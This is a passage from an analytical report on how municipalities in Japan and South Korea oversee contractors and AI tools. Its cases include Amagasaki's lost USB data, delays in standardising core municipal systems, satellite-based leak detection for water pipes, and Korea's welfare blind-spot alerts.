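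As of September 2025, the agency still planned to use AI for custody decisions, but to move from tick-boxes to a tool that learns from written case notes, which could capture details such as the size of a bruise or a child's weight loss. It is not known whether the new tool would be more accurate. To find out, the agency would need to track what happened to the children as well as ask managers whether the scores look right.

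## Contractors and core systems: Amagasaki and the national standardisation

Supervising a contractor is difficult when the people who understand a system work for the contractor. Two Japanese cases illustrate this. Neither is an AI failure, but municipalities buy AI through the same contracting arrangements. In Amagasaki in 2022, a contractor's worker lost USB sticks containing personal data on every resident. In the national standardisation of core systems, the software for 20 basic municipal tasks, more than half of local governments expected to miss the deadline for at least one system, mostly because their contractors had too few engineers.

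### The lost USB sticks

Amagasaki, a city of about 460,000 people near Osaka, hired the IT company BIPROGY (formerly Nihon Unisys) in early 2022, under a contract worth 321 million yen, to help it pay a special benefit to households exempt from residents' tax. After a USB drive was lost, the city asked an academic, a lawyer and an IT official from another city to investigate. Their findings are in *尼崎市USBメモリ―紛失事案に関する調査報告書* (尼崎市USBメモリー紛失事案調査委員会, 2022).

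On the morning of 21 June 2022, a worker from BIPROGY's office in the city's information centre entered the server room and copied the residents' data to a USB stick, then to a development computer and two more sticks. No city official knew about the copying. That evening the worker took the two sticks by train to a call centre in another city, loaded the data there, and went drinking with two BIPROGY employees, with the sticks still in a bag. At about three in the morning the worker woke up in an unfamiliar place without the bag. The worker and the police found it two days later with both sticks inside.

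The files contained the names, addresses and birth dates of 460,517 people, as well as tax data and the bank details of households on public assistance or child allowance. The sticks encrypted their contents and kept a hidden log, which the manufacturer extracted for the investigators. The log recorded no successful login while the sticks were missing, so the committee concluded that no data had leaked from them.

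### What the city knew about the subcontracting

BIPROGY had subcontracted part of the job to another company, which had subcontracted part of it to the worker's employer. The contract required the city's written approval in advance for both steps, and BIPROGY had not asked for it.

City officials told the committee that they had known nothing of this, although some press reports had suggested otherwise. The subcontractors' workers confirmed to the committee that they had instructions to pass themselves off as BIPROGY staff. They used BIPROGY email addresses and signed messages in the company's name. At first meetings, only BIPROGY's own employees exchanged business cards with officials. When BIPROGY requested cards for the server room, ten of the 19 people it listed as its staff worked for the subcontractors.

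The deception explains much of what happened, but the committee also thought the city had relaxed its checks because it saw each contract as a continuation of the last. It recommended that officials ask for a company pass and a driving licence or passport before issuing a server room card, and consider interviewing the applicant, none of which requires knowledge of computers.

### Checks that nobody used

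The contract and the city's own security rules gave officials plenty of ways to find out what BIPROGY was doing.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Written approval before any subcontracting | BIPROGY did not ask for it |
| Regular reports on the handling of personal data | BIPROGY sent none, and the city did not ask for any |
| The city's right to inspect the work and demand information | The city never carried out a security audit of BIPROGY |
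| Audits of contractors and subcontractors "as necessary" | The city treated none as necessary |
| No copying of data without permission | Workers kept dozens of copies of the residents' file on development computers |
| Deletion of data after use, with a certificate | Sticks with data still on them went back into an unlocked drawer |

The committee compared the audit rules to a painted rice cake, a Japanese expression for something that exists only on paper. BIPROGY had never audited its subcontractors.

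Haste was one reason. The city awarded most of the benefit work without competitive bidding, citing urgency. The contract is dated 3 February, but the two sides were still exchanging drafts on 9 March, after the work had begun. Even so, city officials added detailed security clauses, including locked metal cases for carrying data to an outside data-entry site, and BIPROGY accepted them almost unchanged. But the BIPROGY employees who handled the contract ignored it, and one of them went to the call centre and the bar.

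Another reason was that the city's IT section had lost its role of managing the data, which it had held when the city ran a mainframe, a large central computer. The city removed the last of that equipment in February 2021, and departments increasingly dealt with their own contractors. According to 尼崎市USBメモリー紛失事案調査委員会, the IT section's involvement was rapidly disappearing. The committee also wanted the city to settle which office gave final approval to contracts and specifications that followed earlier ones.

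An auditor would have had few records to examine, because the server had only 20 megabytes for its logs, new entries could overwrite old ones, and nobody recorded who had connected which device. The server also accepted any USB stick, and its two cameras had blind spots. An experienced IT official would probably have noticed these faults on a first visit, but an official from the benefits office might not have known to look for them.

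The worker who later lost the sticks had raised a concern in January 2022, emailing a BIPROGY employee to ask whether it was acceptable to use real residents' data on training terminals. The employee said it was. The worker had been told to conceal who their employer was, so they could hardly take the matter to the city.

### What Amagasaki changed

In its response to the report, the city government said it had barred BIPROGY from bidding for 18 months (尼崎市, 2022). It could not simply end the existing contracts, so it planned to replace BIPROGY one system at a time, once it had a stable successor for each. It also cut a deputy mayor's pay by a tenth for one month and reprimanded a bureau chief.

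Six months later, in *ＵＳＢメモリー紛失事案発生後の本市の対応について* (2023), Amagasaki announced a claim of 29.5 million yen against BIPROGY. Most of it was the cost of the investigation. The city claimed nothing for damage to its reputation, which its lawyer thought nearly impossible to prove. A city can therefore use a contract to recover some of the cost of a failure, but it still has to answer to residents for the failure.

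The city also spent more on supervision. It decided to hire an information specialist, added three people to its digital section and arranged for outside experts to audit every system over five years, with internal audits in between. It now sends data to contractors mainly through an online transfer service. This may be the most efficient change, because it removes most of the need to carry data by hand. For the remaining trips, the committee proposed that a city official travel with the data and watch the contractor delete it, which would take staff time on every trip.

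The new audits have already included an AI system for nursery admissions, which the auditors examined in July 2024 on the same day as at least three other systems, according to 尼崎市's *令和6年度 情報セキュリティ外部監査 監査報告書* (2024). The audits' stated purpose was information security, especially how contractors handle personal data. Such an audit can find security lapses such as an unlocked drawer, but it is not designed to check whether the AI allocates nursery places correctly. The following year's audits covered other systems, including ones for health insurance and pensions, according to 尼崎市's *令和7年度 情報セキュリティ外部監査 監査報告書* (2025).

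### Twenty core systems and one deadline

Many municipalities share Amagasaki's dependence on one supplier, and the national government has tried to reduce it by making municipal software more alike. Municipalities used to have their core systems customised, so each system had to be altered separately whenever national rules changed. A 2021 law requires local governments to use software that meets national specifications for 20 tasks, including resident records, local taxes, public assistance, child allowance, health insurance and long-term care insurance. 総務省 explains in *地方公共団体情報システムの標準化・ガバメントクラウドについて* (2026) that the aim is to save money and free staff for work with residents.

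The government set a deadline of March 2026. Municipalities must also try to run the new software on the government cloud, a shared platform of rented computing services, though the law does not strictly require them to use it.

The Digital Agency (デジタル庁), which leads the programme, repeatedly underestimated the delays. In October 2023 it expected 702 of 34,592 systems to be hard to move in time (デジタル庁, *移行困難システムの把握に関する調査における調査結果の概要（令和5年10月調査時点）*, 2024). By the end of October 2025 the number was 5,009 (デジタル庁, *特定移行支援システムの該当見込み（概要）（令和７年10月末時点）*, 2025), and it rose by almost 80 per cent in the next two months (デジタル庁, *特定移行支援システムの該当見込み（概要）（令和７年12月末時点）*, 2026).

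| Date of forecast | Systems expected to be late | Share of all systems | Local governments affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 702 | 2% | 171 |
| July 2025 | 3,770 | 11% | 643 |
| October 2025 | 5,009 | 14% | 743 |
| December 2025 | 8,956 | 26% | 935 of 1,788 |

The 2023 survey used a slightly different category, but that cannot explain the later rise. About 95 per cent of the late systems in December 2025 (8,539) were late because contractors lacked resources or had similar delays. The agency said that the move and the period just after it had needed more systems engineers than contractors expected, and that contractors had drastically revised their schedules. When a large supplier does this, many of its clients fall behind at the same time, however well each has prepared.

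The December count is a forecast, and the final number may be higher. By the end of January 2026, contractors had moved 13,283 systems, or 38 per cent. For the forecast to be right, they had to move about 12,350 more in the two months before the deadline. Systems that missed the deadline have about five more years.

Itabashi, one of Tokyo's special wards, had been preparing since 2022 and had planned to switch to standardised systems in January 2026. The supplier of its resident records system ran short of staff and pushed back integration tests due in July 2025, according to the ward's *自治体情報システムの標準化移行延伸について* (2025). By then the suppliers of other systems were also late, including those for public assistance, disability welfare and child allowance.

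The new systems also cost more to run. According to 日本時事新聞's *自治体システム、移行後の運用経費は1.8倍 デジタル庁検討会が標準化の検証開始* (2026), the Digital Agency estimated in November 2026 that running costs would rise from about 140 billion yen before the move to about 250 billion after it. The original target was to cut them by 30 per cent from the fiscal 2018 level. The agency acknowledged that the programme had not had the effect it hoped for, and set up a panel to review it.

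At a ministry study group in July 2026, one participant complained that the programme had put the deadline first, and that this had led to poor coordination and higher costs. Another still saw the common systems as a good base for spreading AI to small municipalities. Both comments are in 総務省's *地方自治体におけるＡＩトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（第１回）議事概要* (2026). They are compatible, since common software can be useful even if the government introduced it badly.

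### The IT staff who remain

Supervising contractors through such a change would be a full-time job, which the 189 small municipalities with one digital official or none cannot staff. If a lone official works 1,800 hours a year and can spend a quarter of them on the 20 core systems, that leaves about 22 hours, or three working days, for each system. In that time the official has to oversee the contract, the tests, the bills and any AI the supplier adds.

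In papers for a 2025 working group on AI, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) counted 1,083 of 1,741 municipalities (62 per cent) with a chief information officer, but only 569 (33 per cent) with an aide to that officer. The difference matters because the chief is often a senior generalist. In Amagasaki, the chief is a deputy mayor, and the aide's post is for the information specialist.

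Small municipalities also tend to know less about how software fits their own work. *Size Matters in Municipal Digital Transformation* (Hamaguchi, 2022) reports a survey of local governments in late 2021 that received 747 replies, a response rate of 42 per cent. Only 21 per cent of municipalities with fewer than 50,000 residents said that going digital had led them to review their workflow and organisation, compared with 72 per cent of those with 300,000 or more. An office that has not worked out how it handles an application will struggle to specify software for it. However, the survey is five years old, and the standardisation has since forced many municipalities to look at their procedures.

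Size is not a guarantee, however. Amagasaki had a proper IT section and still did not know who was in its server room.

### How supervision passes to the contractor

A municipality usually has a sensible reason for outsourcing a task, such as having to pay a benefit within months. At first, officials who used to do the work can judge whether the contractor does it well. Then they rotate to other departments, as child protection staff do, and the office may soon have nobody who has ever done the job without the contractor. The contractor's workers often stay longer, and some of those in Amagasaki had dealt with the city for more than ten years.

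The new officials have to write the next specification for a system they do not understand. They can reuse the previous text or ask the contractor what to write. Either way, the specification ends up describing what the contractor already does. Rival companies then struggle to bid, because only the contractor knows the details. The committee in Amagasaki saw BIPROGY's long experience with the city as one cause of this lock-in.

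Officials who could not write the specification also have trouble testing the product. In December 2025, with many municipalities about to switch systems over the New Year holiday, the government asked them to make sure that they had enough time for tests, that the test scenarios had no obvious gaps, and that the results were good enough to go ahead. The final decision was each municipality's responsibility, as デジタル庁 noted in *標準準拠システムへの円滑かつ安全な移行に係る留意事項について* (2025). This is sound advice for a city with engineers, but a town with one IT official would probably have to ask the contractor whether the scenarios had gaps.

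A leak of personal data in Hyogo Prefecture in October 2025 shows why testing matters even when the specification is right. The prefecture's contractor for a shopping voucher scheme wanted to let applicants view the details of their applications. A subcontractor warned that this could leak personal data, and the two companies agreed to display only the status of each application. One of the subcontractor's employees then built the riskier version anyway, without consulting a superior, according to 兵庫県's *はばタンPay+個人情報漏えいにかかる検証結果報告等について* (2026). A test in which someone tried to view another person's application might have caught the problem, which a review of the agreed design would have missed.

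The contractor ends up assessing its own work. BIPROGY told Amagasaki who its staff were, and it was supposed to certify that it had deleted the data. Since the standardisation, suppliers have also been advising on the costs of the systems they run. Hitachi Systems, for example, offers to analyse its clients' cloud use and reduce their bills, according to ジチタイワークスWEB's *マイナンバー利用事務系でもAIを使って業務を効率化* (2026), a sponsored article. In April 2026, デジタル庁 chose 20 firms to study how to run the systems better after the move, including Hitachi Systems and other suppliers of core systems. These suppliers know the software best, but they also stand to gain or lose from the findings.

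The same company is now adding AI to its core systems. In the city of Nara, it has tested generative AI that transcribes and summarises interviews, and the city plans to use it fully in fiscal 2026. Staff quoted in the article said the records contained almost no errors. Staff can check such summaries from memory, but if an AI ranks applications or flags suspicious claims, a municipality without its own tests would have only the supplier's figures to judge it by. Slight errors in a ranking may also draw no complaints, whereas a payroll failure usually draws them within days.

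### The case for outsourcing

A small town could never hire all the specialists that a supplier has. It would need people who understand databases, security, tax rules and now AI, and it would not have enough work for them all even if they agreed to move there. A company with hundreds of clients can employ a specialist in each field, and when tax rules change it can update its software once for all of them. Hitachi Systems says in an advertisement that it moved all 477 of its client organisations as planned, by starting early and shifting staff between departments. If that is right, it did something that few of those clients could have managed alone.

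Doing the work in-house is not necessarily safer either. Amagasaki's officials kept a register of their own USB sticks, but did not record what they used them for or whether they had deleted the data. The committee also found that the city and BIPROGY had exchanged confidential files using passwords such as "amagasaki", and had kept the same passwords when people changed jobs.

Larger organisations have more choice. A participant in the ministry's July 2026 study group said that national officials had built their own generative AI platform instead of leaving it to outside firms, because they needed a secure environment quickly. Most towns cannot do the same, so they have to work out how much control they can keep while a contractor does the work.

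### Contract terms that preserve control

Amagasaki had audit rights but did not use them. A clause that allows audits "as necessary" leaves the decision to officials who are busy and trust the supplier. A better clause would fix a date and a budget, name an outside auditor and cover every subcontractor. The committee that investigated the city's lost USB drive (尼崎市USBメモリー紛失事案調査委員会) also recommended separate contracts with the companies that do the work or, when time is short, one contract with a consortium in which each firm is responsible for its own part. With either arrangement, the city would at least know which companies were doing the work.

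The contract should specify what the system logs, how long the contractor keeps the logs, and that the municipality can get a copy it can read without the supplier's help. For an AI system, useful logs would include the input, the output, the model version and any correction by an official. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a rise in errors followed an update. The lone IT official will not have time to read the logs every week, but can pass them to an auditor or another municipality's specialist to examine.

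Independent testing requires someone other than the builder to try the product before the municipality accepts it, and again after major changes. For AI, the municipality can test the product on its own past cases, with known outcomes, that the contractor has never seen. Officials who know the work can choose these cases without understanding the software, much as child guidance centres tested the national abuse tool on 100 of their own cases. They may still need a specialist to design the test and interpret the results, which is one reason for small municipalities to buy jointly. The contract should let the municipality withhold payment until the product passes, since a failed test otherwise gives it little leverage over a supplier it cannot replace.

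The national government has a guideline on buying and using generative AI. Its 2026 list of priority digital policies also includes a review of how it evaluates bids for government systems that rely on AI. This work could spare municipalities some of the drafting, though Amagasaki's security clauses were already detailed.

Exit clauses oblige a departing contractor to hand over the data in a usable form, help its successor and keep the old system running during the handover, at a price agreed in advance. Amagasaki's slow separation from BIPROGY shows why a municipality should agree these terms before it becomes unhappy with its supplier. Standardisation should make it easier to change suppliers, because competing products now have to meet the same specifications. But an exit clause is of little use if there is no other supplier. In December 2025, 97 local governments saw no prospect of finding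 replacements for a total of 184 core systems whose suppliers had decided not to build versions that met the national standard.

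## Water pipe inspection in Toyota City

A municipality that cannot inspect its supplier's software can still check the results if they concern something physical. Toyota City, near Nagoya, has used AI to look for leaking water pipes since about 2021. A crew checks each place the AI marks by listening for a leak, and digs if it hears one.

Toyota City, where the carmaker Toyota has its headquarters, has about 416,000 residents and 3,685 km of water pipes. It loses around 7 per cent of its water to leaks, according to *Water digital transformation* (2024), a presentation by the city and its suppliers. The pipes run under busy streets and through mountain villages, and most leaks stay underground, unnoticed until someone looks for them.

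### From radio waves to a street

国土交通省's *DXを用いた漏水調査等のスクリーニング技術についての導入の手引き* (2025), a guide for water utilities from Japan's infrastructure ministry, gives the fullest account of the method. A satellite sends microwaves towards the ground and records the reflections. The waves are long enough to reach two or three metres into the soil. Wet soil reflects them differently from dry soil, and the reflection also depends on whether the soil is soaked with tap water or with rain or other natural water. A model trained on these differences first separates water from everything else and then tap water from other water.

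The supplier lays the result over a map of the city's pipes and marks each likely leak with a circle 200 metres across. City staff then walk the roads inside the circles with listening equipment. The city chose the system because it was quick and its results did not vary with the experience of the person making the judgement.

The AI therefore only selects where people look. In the coverage formula, this reduces the number of cases to check instead of adding hours.

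### What the city found

A survey planned to take five years took about seven months and found more than three times as many leaks as before, according to papers the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) prepared for its AI study group in July 2026. According to the infrastructure ministry's guide, crews used to find 69 leaks a year in 80 km of pipe, and with the satellite they found 259 in 2,217 km.

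The 2,217 km seems to be the length the satellite scanned, and crews walked far less. Dividing leaks by that distance gives 0.1 per kilometre, compared with 0.9 under the old method, but this probably understates the new method's results. ARC WATCHING's *人工衛星観測データ活用による水道DXが進む* (2024) reports that the city cut the distance it searched to a tenth. If that means a tenth of the scanned length, crews walked about 220 km and found 1.2 leaks per kilometre. On this reckoning, most of the threefold increase in leaks found came from walking almost three times as much pipe as in an earlier year, and the satellite's better targeting raised the number found per kilometre by about a third.

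At the city's usual pace of 80 km a year, crews would have taken almost 28 years to cover 2,217 km, so the five-year figure comes from a plan.

Both ministries report that the survey cost less, but neither gives an amount. The city's presentation cites savings of up to 65 per cent in cost and 85 per cent in time for a later product from another company, Tenchijin. The product scores 100-metre squares for their risk of leaks, using pipe records and satellite data such as ground temperature.

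According to *衛星ＡＩ活用型漏水調査事業* (2025), a report by the city of Koriyama, Toyota's crews had searched 556 zones and found leaks in 154. The other 402, or 72 per cent, were apparently false alarms. Each one sent a few people along several hundred metres of road for nothing, but the same number in child protection would send officials to the homes of hundreds of families who had done nothing wrong.

Other municipalities that used satellite surveys have had similar hit rates. The figures for Wakayama come from Wakayama City's *衛星画像を活用した水道管の漏水調査について* (2025).

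| Municipality | Zones searched | Zones with leaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 556 | 154 | 28% |
| Kamogawa | 148 | 50 | 34% |
| Koriyama, by March 2025 | 228 | 63 | 28% |
| Wakayama, by November 2025 | 134 | at most 31 | at most 23% |

A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many leaks crews would have found anyway, which can be roughly estimated for Koriyama. Its 228 zones contained 105 km of pipe, and its earlier surveys had found one leak for every 3.6 km. At that rate, crews would have found about 29 leaks, but they found 68. The satellite data therefore led them to areas with more leaks per kilometre, although the earlier surveys may have covered different kinds of pipe.

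The financial gain was much smaller, presumably because Koriyama now also had to pay for the satellite analysis. Its cost per leak fell by 7 per cent, from 216,000 to 201,000 yen. Morioka, in northern Japan, tried the survey in a district where the position of many pipes was unknown, and the hit rate was lower than the city had hoped.

### What a crew can and cannot hear

Checking a zone is inexpensive but takes skill. An inspector presses a metal rod against a water meter, valve or hydrant and listens at the other end for escaping water. This shows whether there is a leak nearby, but not where it is. The inspector can then locate the leak by moving an electronic detector along the road until the sound is loudest.

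Another method uses two sensors L metres apart on the same pipe. If the sound of a leak travels along the pipe at v metres per second and reaches one sensor t seconds before the other, the leak is (L − v × t) ÷ 2 metres from the nearer sensor.

Traffic and factories can drown out the sound of a leak, and a pipe under a slope, gravel or undergrowth is hard to follow on foot. Some noises sound very much like leaks, and telling them apart takes practice, according to *漏水防止計画作業について* (2018), an article by Tokyo's waterworks bureau (東京都水道局). The bureau surveys roads at night, when there is less traffic, and has run its own training centre since 2005.

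When a repair crew digs, it will discover if the inspector mistook another noise for a leak, but nobody digs where the inspector heard nothing. Some of Toyota's 402 false alarms may therefore have been real leaks that the inspectors missed. Koriyama plans to keep watching the zones where its crews found nothing.

Part of the satellite's appeal is that traffic noise does not affect it, but crews checking its results at a busy junction still have to listen for leaks over the traffic. Fukuoka dealt with this by attaching sensors at 50 points in the city, including on pipes under railways and main roads, to check for leaks every day.

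Narrowing the search may make inspectors more attentive. Officials in Kamogawa had the impression that contractors concentrated better when they covered a smaller area. In the city of Fukushima, which uses a risk map, the share of house-to-house checks that found a leak rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent in a year, according to 国土交通省's *人工衛星画像を用いた漏水リスク評価*. Even at the higher rate, inspectors find a leak at only one house in 200, so the work is still monotonous.

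### The leaks outside the circles

Crews count false alarms as part of their normal work, because they visit every zone the AI marks. They have no reason to visit the rest of the network, so a leak the AI missed stays unrecorded until water comes up through the road or a resident complains.

Koriyama reported finding some such leaks outside its marked zones and wants to analyse why. For Tenchijin's risk map, the United Nations Development Programme page *KnoWaterleak* reports that in one municipality 40 per cent of the detected leaks were in the 20 per cent of the network rated high-risk. The page presents this as a success, and the high-risk areas did have twice their share of the detected leaks. But a utility that searched only those areas would have missed the other 60 per cent.

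A hit rate doesn't measure how many leaks the AI misses. In a hypothetical city with 5,000 zones, the AI marks 500, and crews find leaks in 140 of those. The table gives two possibilities for the 4,500 zones that nobody has searched, assuming for simplicity that crews hear every leak in the zones they search.

| Invented city | Few missed leaks | Many missed leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked zones with leaks | 140 of 500 | 140 of 500 |
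| Unmarked zones with leaks | 90 of 4,500 (2%) | 360 of 4,500 (8%) |
| Share of all leaking zones that the AI marked | 61% | 28% |
| Leaking zones expected in a random sample of 150 unmarked zones | 3 | 12 |

In both cases the city would report a hit rate of 28 per cent, but in one the AI would have missed most of the leaking zones. Searching 150 randomly chosen unmarked zones would usually tell the two cases apart, and would add 30 per cent to the crews' work.

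Checking a random sample of the pipes that crews now skip would use only part of the money saved by using the satellite. Yatsushiro City's *令和７年度 衛生画像解析活用漏水調査事業 実績概要* (2026) puts the cost of listening for leaks along all 542 km of the city's pipes at 40.6 million yen. With the satellite, crews search 59 km and the total falls to 13.1 million yen, a saving of 27.5 million. Adding a random 5 per cent of the remaining pipes, about 24 km, would cost between 1.8 and 3.6 million yen at the rates in the city's estimate.

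Cities that continue their old surveys get this information anyway. Fukuoka used to check about 3,000 of its 4,100 km of pipe by ear each year, and it has continued its conventional surveys alongside the satellite. The city says this makes the benefit of the new technology hard to measure. But crews who still listen outside the marked zones can find leaks the satellite missed, if someone compares the two sets of results.

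Gifu began to collect similar evidence. Its system rates pipes on five levels of risk. 国土交通省's *IoT活用推進モデル事業（岐阜市上下水道事業部）* reports that the cost per leak fell by about 30 per cent after crews had checked the two highest levels. A later version from 国土交通省 gives a saving of 16 per cent with the middle level included. According to the earlier version, an overall evaluation would follow once crews had also checked the low-risk pipes, where missed leaks would show up, but the later version covers only high and medium risk.

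Water meters offer a cheaper but less precise check. A utility can divide its network into districts and measure the flow into each one late at night, when people use little water. If the flow stays high, water is probably escaping, whether or not the AI has marked the area. Morioka has completed 89 of 96 planned districts. But meters and valves cost money, and in thinly populated areas a district may be too large to narrow the search much.

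Without such checks, a utility can easily mistake a shorter list for a better one. In fiscal 2025, 11 municipalities in Okayama Prefecture ordered a joint survey that marked 1,212 zones containing 9.7 per cent of their pipe length. The prefecture's *「衛星画像による広域的漏水調査推進事業」業務完了報告* compares this favourably with about 20 per cent elsewhere. A smaller area means less walking, but the prefecture wrote this before the ground search, so it could not yet know whether the pipes the AI had ruled out were sound or leaking.

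### Fewer engineers and older pipes

The utilities that buy these surveys have far fewer staff than in the 1990s, and their pipes are ageing fast. By March 2023, 180,000 km of Japan's water pipes, or 24 per cent, were past their statutory life of 40 years, according to a 2025 study group report from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2043 the length will reach 520,000 km, or 69 per cent. Even if no more staff left, each employee would then have nearly three times as much pipe over 40 years old to look after as in 2023.

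According to the infrastructure ministry's guide, small and medium-sized utilities find it hard to pass on technical know-how, and utilities in Miyagi Prefecture attract too few applicants for the posts they advertise. Aizuwakamatsu, in Fukushima Prefecture, bought its satellite survey partly to make up for the skills it was losing as older staff retired.

A ground search can largely replace an engineer's review of the AI's output in determining whether a pipe is leaking. A contractor's crew can do the search, and digging corrects some of its mistakes. The crew must be skilled at listening for leaks. People with that skill are also scarce, but a utility can hire them for a few months at a time.

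Decisions about which pipes to replace first are harder to check. A small leak on the only main to a hospital may matter more than a large one under a field, and digging up the pipes can't show which should come first. Toyota City uses a separate AI system for this work, made by the company Fracta. It combines pipe records with more than 1,000 environmental variables to estimate how likely each pipe is to break. The city worried that the software would set one order of priority while field staff kept using their own.

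It therefore held meetings with veteran employees and retirees. They picked out pipes whose breaks had caused, or would cause, serious trouble. For each pipe diameter, they estimated how many people a repair would need, how long it would take and how many water trucks the city would have to send. They then adjusted the figures for local conditions, such as travel time and what the pipe supplies. The city uses the results to weight the software's ranking.

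This is a sensible way to keep knowledge that would otherwise be lost when veteran staff leave, and it gives newer staff written reasons they can challenge. But the weights reflect the network as the veterans knew it. If a clinic moves or the city closes a reservoir, someone has to notice that the weights are out of date.

Missed leaks could also distort these priorities. Toyota City bought the satellite survey partly to collect leak records from its mountain areas, where it had none, and so improve Fracta's predictions. If the satellite tends to miss leaks in certain kinds of ground, Fracta's system may rate the pipes there as being in good condition, and the city may put off replacing them.

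### Who would notice a change in the model

A model can drift, meaning that it becomes less accurate as conditions or the software change. Drift can lower the hit rate, but so can successful repairs, because they leave fewer leaks for the next survey. Inspecting a random sample of unmarked zones helps to separate the two causes. If leaks are becoming rarer, crews should find fewer both inside and outside the circles. If the hit rate falls inside while more leaks turn up outside, the model has probably got worse.

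The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to keep the records in the same form for years and know what else has changed. High groundwater, for example, can make the satellite's results unusable, and some utilities in Hyogo Prefecture stayed out of a joint survey partly for that reason. An engineer who knows the area might recognise that groundwater caused the poor results, while a newcomer might blame the crew.

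Suppliers make this harder because most do not publish how their analysis works. The infrastructure ministry's guide therefore advises utilities to agree on how to judge the results before work starts. Gifu's supplier has not disclosed how it sets its risk levels, so the city has to decide what a "level 4" pipe means. Utilities can also become dependent on contractors, as Amagasaki did. Mizunami, in Gifu Prefecture, gave its second survey to the same company as its first, without competition, because only that company could use the data from the first.

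A small utility also has too few results of its own to notice such a change. The smallest participant in Okayama's survey has only 11 marked zones, so the prefecture could learn far more by combining the results from all 1,212 zones.

Joint orders are already common. Hirakata City's *水道管路の漏水調査の取組について* (2026) describes one by seven municipalities in Osaka Prefecture, and Kumamoto Prefecture placed the order that included Yatsushiro. So far, municipalities have used them mainly to share costs and paperwork. They could also jointly pay for one engineer to choose the random samples, compare results between towns and question the supplier, a job few of the towns could fill alone.

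## Welfare warnings in South Korea

South Korea looks for people in financial trouble much as Toyota City looks for leaking pipes. Software searches records and flags likely cases, which local officials then check. A family in debt can be harder to find than a pipe, though, because it may have moved without telling anyone.

In February 2014, a mother and two daughters in Songpa, a district of Seoul, took their own lives. They left their last rent and utility payments with a note of apology. South Korean benefits normally go only to people who apply for them, so after the deaths the government decided to look for people in need who had not applied. It has run the welfare blind spot detection system (복지 사각지대 발굴시스템) for this purpose since December 2015.

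### From unpaid bills to a list of names

The Ministry of Health and Welfare collects 47 types of record from 21 institutions, including records of power and water cuts, health insurance arrears, high medical spending and business closures. About nine million people appear in the records. An AI model estimates who is most likely to be in crisis, and the ministry sends local governments the names of roughly 150,000 people, fewer than 2 per cent of the total. Local offices can also search the records and choose more people themselves.

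The lists used to arrive every two months, and later every three. The ministry planned five rounds for 2026, according to *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold* (Park, 2026). The round that began in October covered about 190,000 people, according to *복지부, 19만명 대상 복지사각지대 발굴…사금융 피해자 '긴급의뢰 체계' 가동* (신, 2026).

An official at the neighbourhood office then tries to contact each person, finds out how the household is living and decides whether it needs help. The official arranges a public benefit if the household qualifies for one and looks for private aid if it doesn't. This is case review of everyone the AI selects, so, as with Toyota City's leaks, it should catch most false alarms but not the cases the AI missed.

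The same neighbourhood officials visit families on a separate list of children at risk. That list draws on 44 types of record, such as missed vaccinations and long absences from school.

### How much time there is for each name

The blind spot system flagged 1.37 million people in 2025, up from 323,000 in 2016 but slightly down from 1.42 million in 2024.

South Korea has about 3,500 neighbourhood and township offices, so each had an average of roughly 390 flagged people in 2025, or one or two every working day. The time available for each person follows from the same arithmetic as the coverage formula:

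**minutes per person = (officials × hours a year × share of time spent on the lists × 60) ÷ people flagged**

The staffing in the table is assumed, with each official working 1,800 hours a year.

| Officials in the office | Share of their time on the lists | Flagged people per official | Minutes per flagged person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 390 | 69 |
| 3 | 10% | 130 | 83 |
| 3 | 25% | 130 | 208 |
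| 3 | 50% | 130 | 415 |

In an hour, an official can make several phone calls and briefly visit someone who lives nearby and is at home, but cannot return three times to a locked door or help a sick person apply for a benefit. With three and a half hours, the official could do most of this for an average case. Time is therefore tight in some of these offices, but not hopelessly short if managers protect it from other work.

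The names also arrive in batches. A batch of 190,000 people means about 54 for each office. If a visit takes an hour including travel, one official needs nearly a week and a half of work to visit everyone once.

Many visits lead to no support. Asia Business Daily's *'Visiting Welfare'... Minimizing Welfare Blind Spots by Identifying Targets* (2024) reports that officials in Seoul visited 260,000 households in 2023 and supported about 40,000 of them. That rate of about 15% is lower than the hit rate in Toyota City's search for leaks, though the Seoul visits covered vulnerable groups in general as well as people the system had flagged. Small places can still attempt a full survey. Asia Business Daily's *Gokseong County to Eliminate Welfare Blind Spots... Full Survey of At-Risk Households* (2025) reports that investigators in Gokseong, a rural county in the south-west, visited 4,167 households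 in two months in early 2025.

South Korea's welfare offices seem to have gained work faster than staff. According to a report from the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a state research institute, the government hired more front-line officials while the work of finding people in need kept growing (함영진, 이현주 and colleagues (2023), *복지 전달체계 혁신을 위한 대안적 고찰*). To keep the number of flags per official at its 2016 level, the government would have needed more than four times as many officials by 2025. As in Japanese child protection, a workforce can grow and still be too small for its workload.

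### What counts as support

The ministry's main measure of success is the share of flagged people who receive some kind of support. It rose from 16 per cent in 2015 to 64 per cent in 2025, the highest yet. But according to Park, more people received private aid (579,000) than public services such as the basic living allowance (298,000).

| Outcome in 2025 | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
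| Public services | 298,000 | 22% |
| Private aid | 579,000 | 42% |
| No recorded support | about 490,000 | 36% |

The people without support include some who did not need it, some who refused it and some whom officials never reached. The share contacted is therefore at least 64 per cent and could be much higher.

Of the 9.45 million people the system has flagged since 2015, only 1.4 per cent received emergency welfare and fewer than half received any service, according to 서울신문's *위기신호 945만명 찾고도…긴급복지 손길은 고작 1.4%* (2026). That 1.4 per cent is about 132,000 people. The 9.45 million total may count people again each time they return to a list.

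Officials told 함영진 and colleagues that they often found people in difficulty whose households did not qualify for any public benefit. The private aid they could find was often not what the person wanted. These officials had enough skill to see the problem, and possibly enough time, but lacked the authority to fix it.

The researchers also found that processing the lists had become a goal in itself. Offices tended to close a case once they had arranged a single public or private service. A food parcel could count as a success for a family that was months behind on its rent. The government judged the policy mainly by the number of people flagged and services arranged, and treated the occasional rescue as proof that it worked. Nobody had properly checked whether the flagged people were in crisis or whether they got the help they needed.

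This makes regional comparisons difficult. In 2025 Sejong supported 95 per cent of the people flagged there and South Chungcheong 90 per cent, far above the national average. Their officials may be more thorough, but private aid also varies from place to place. *빅데이터 정보시스템 활용 현황과 과제* (김은하, 2022) raises this problem. A better measure would be whether the unpaid bills that triggered the flag were still unpaid six months later. The ministry already collects much of the data for this.

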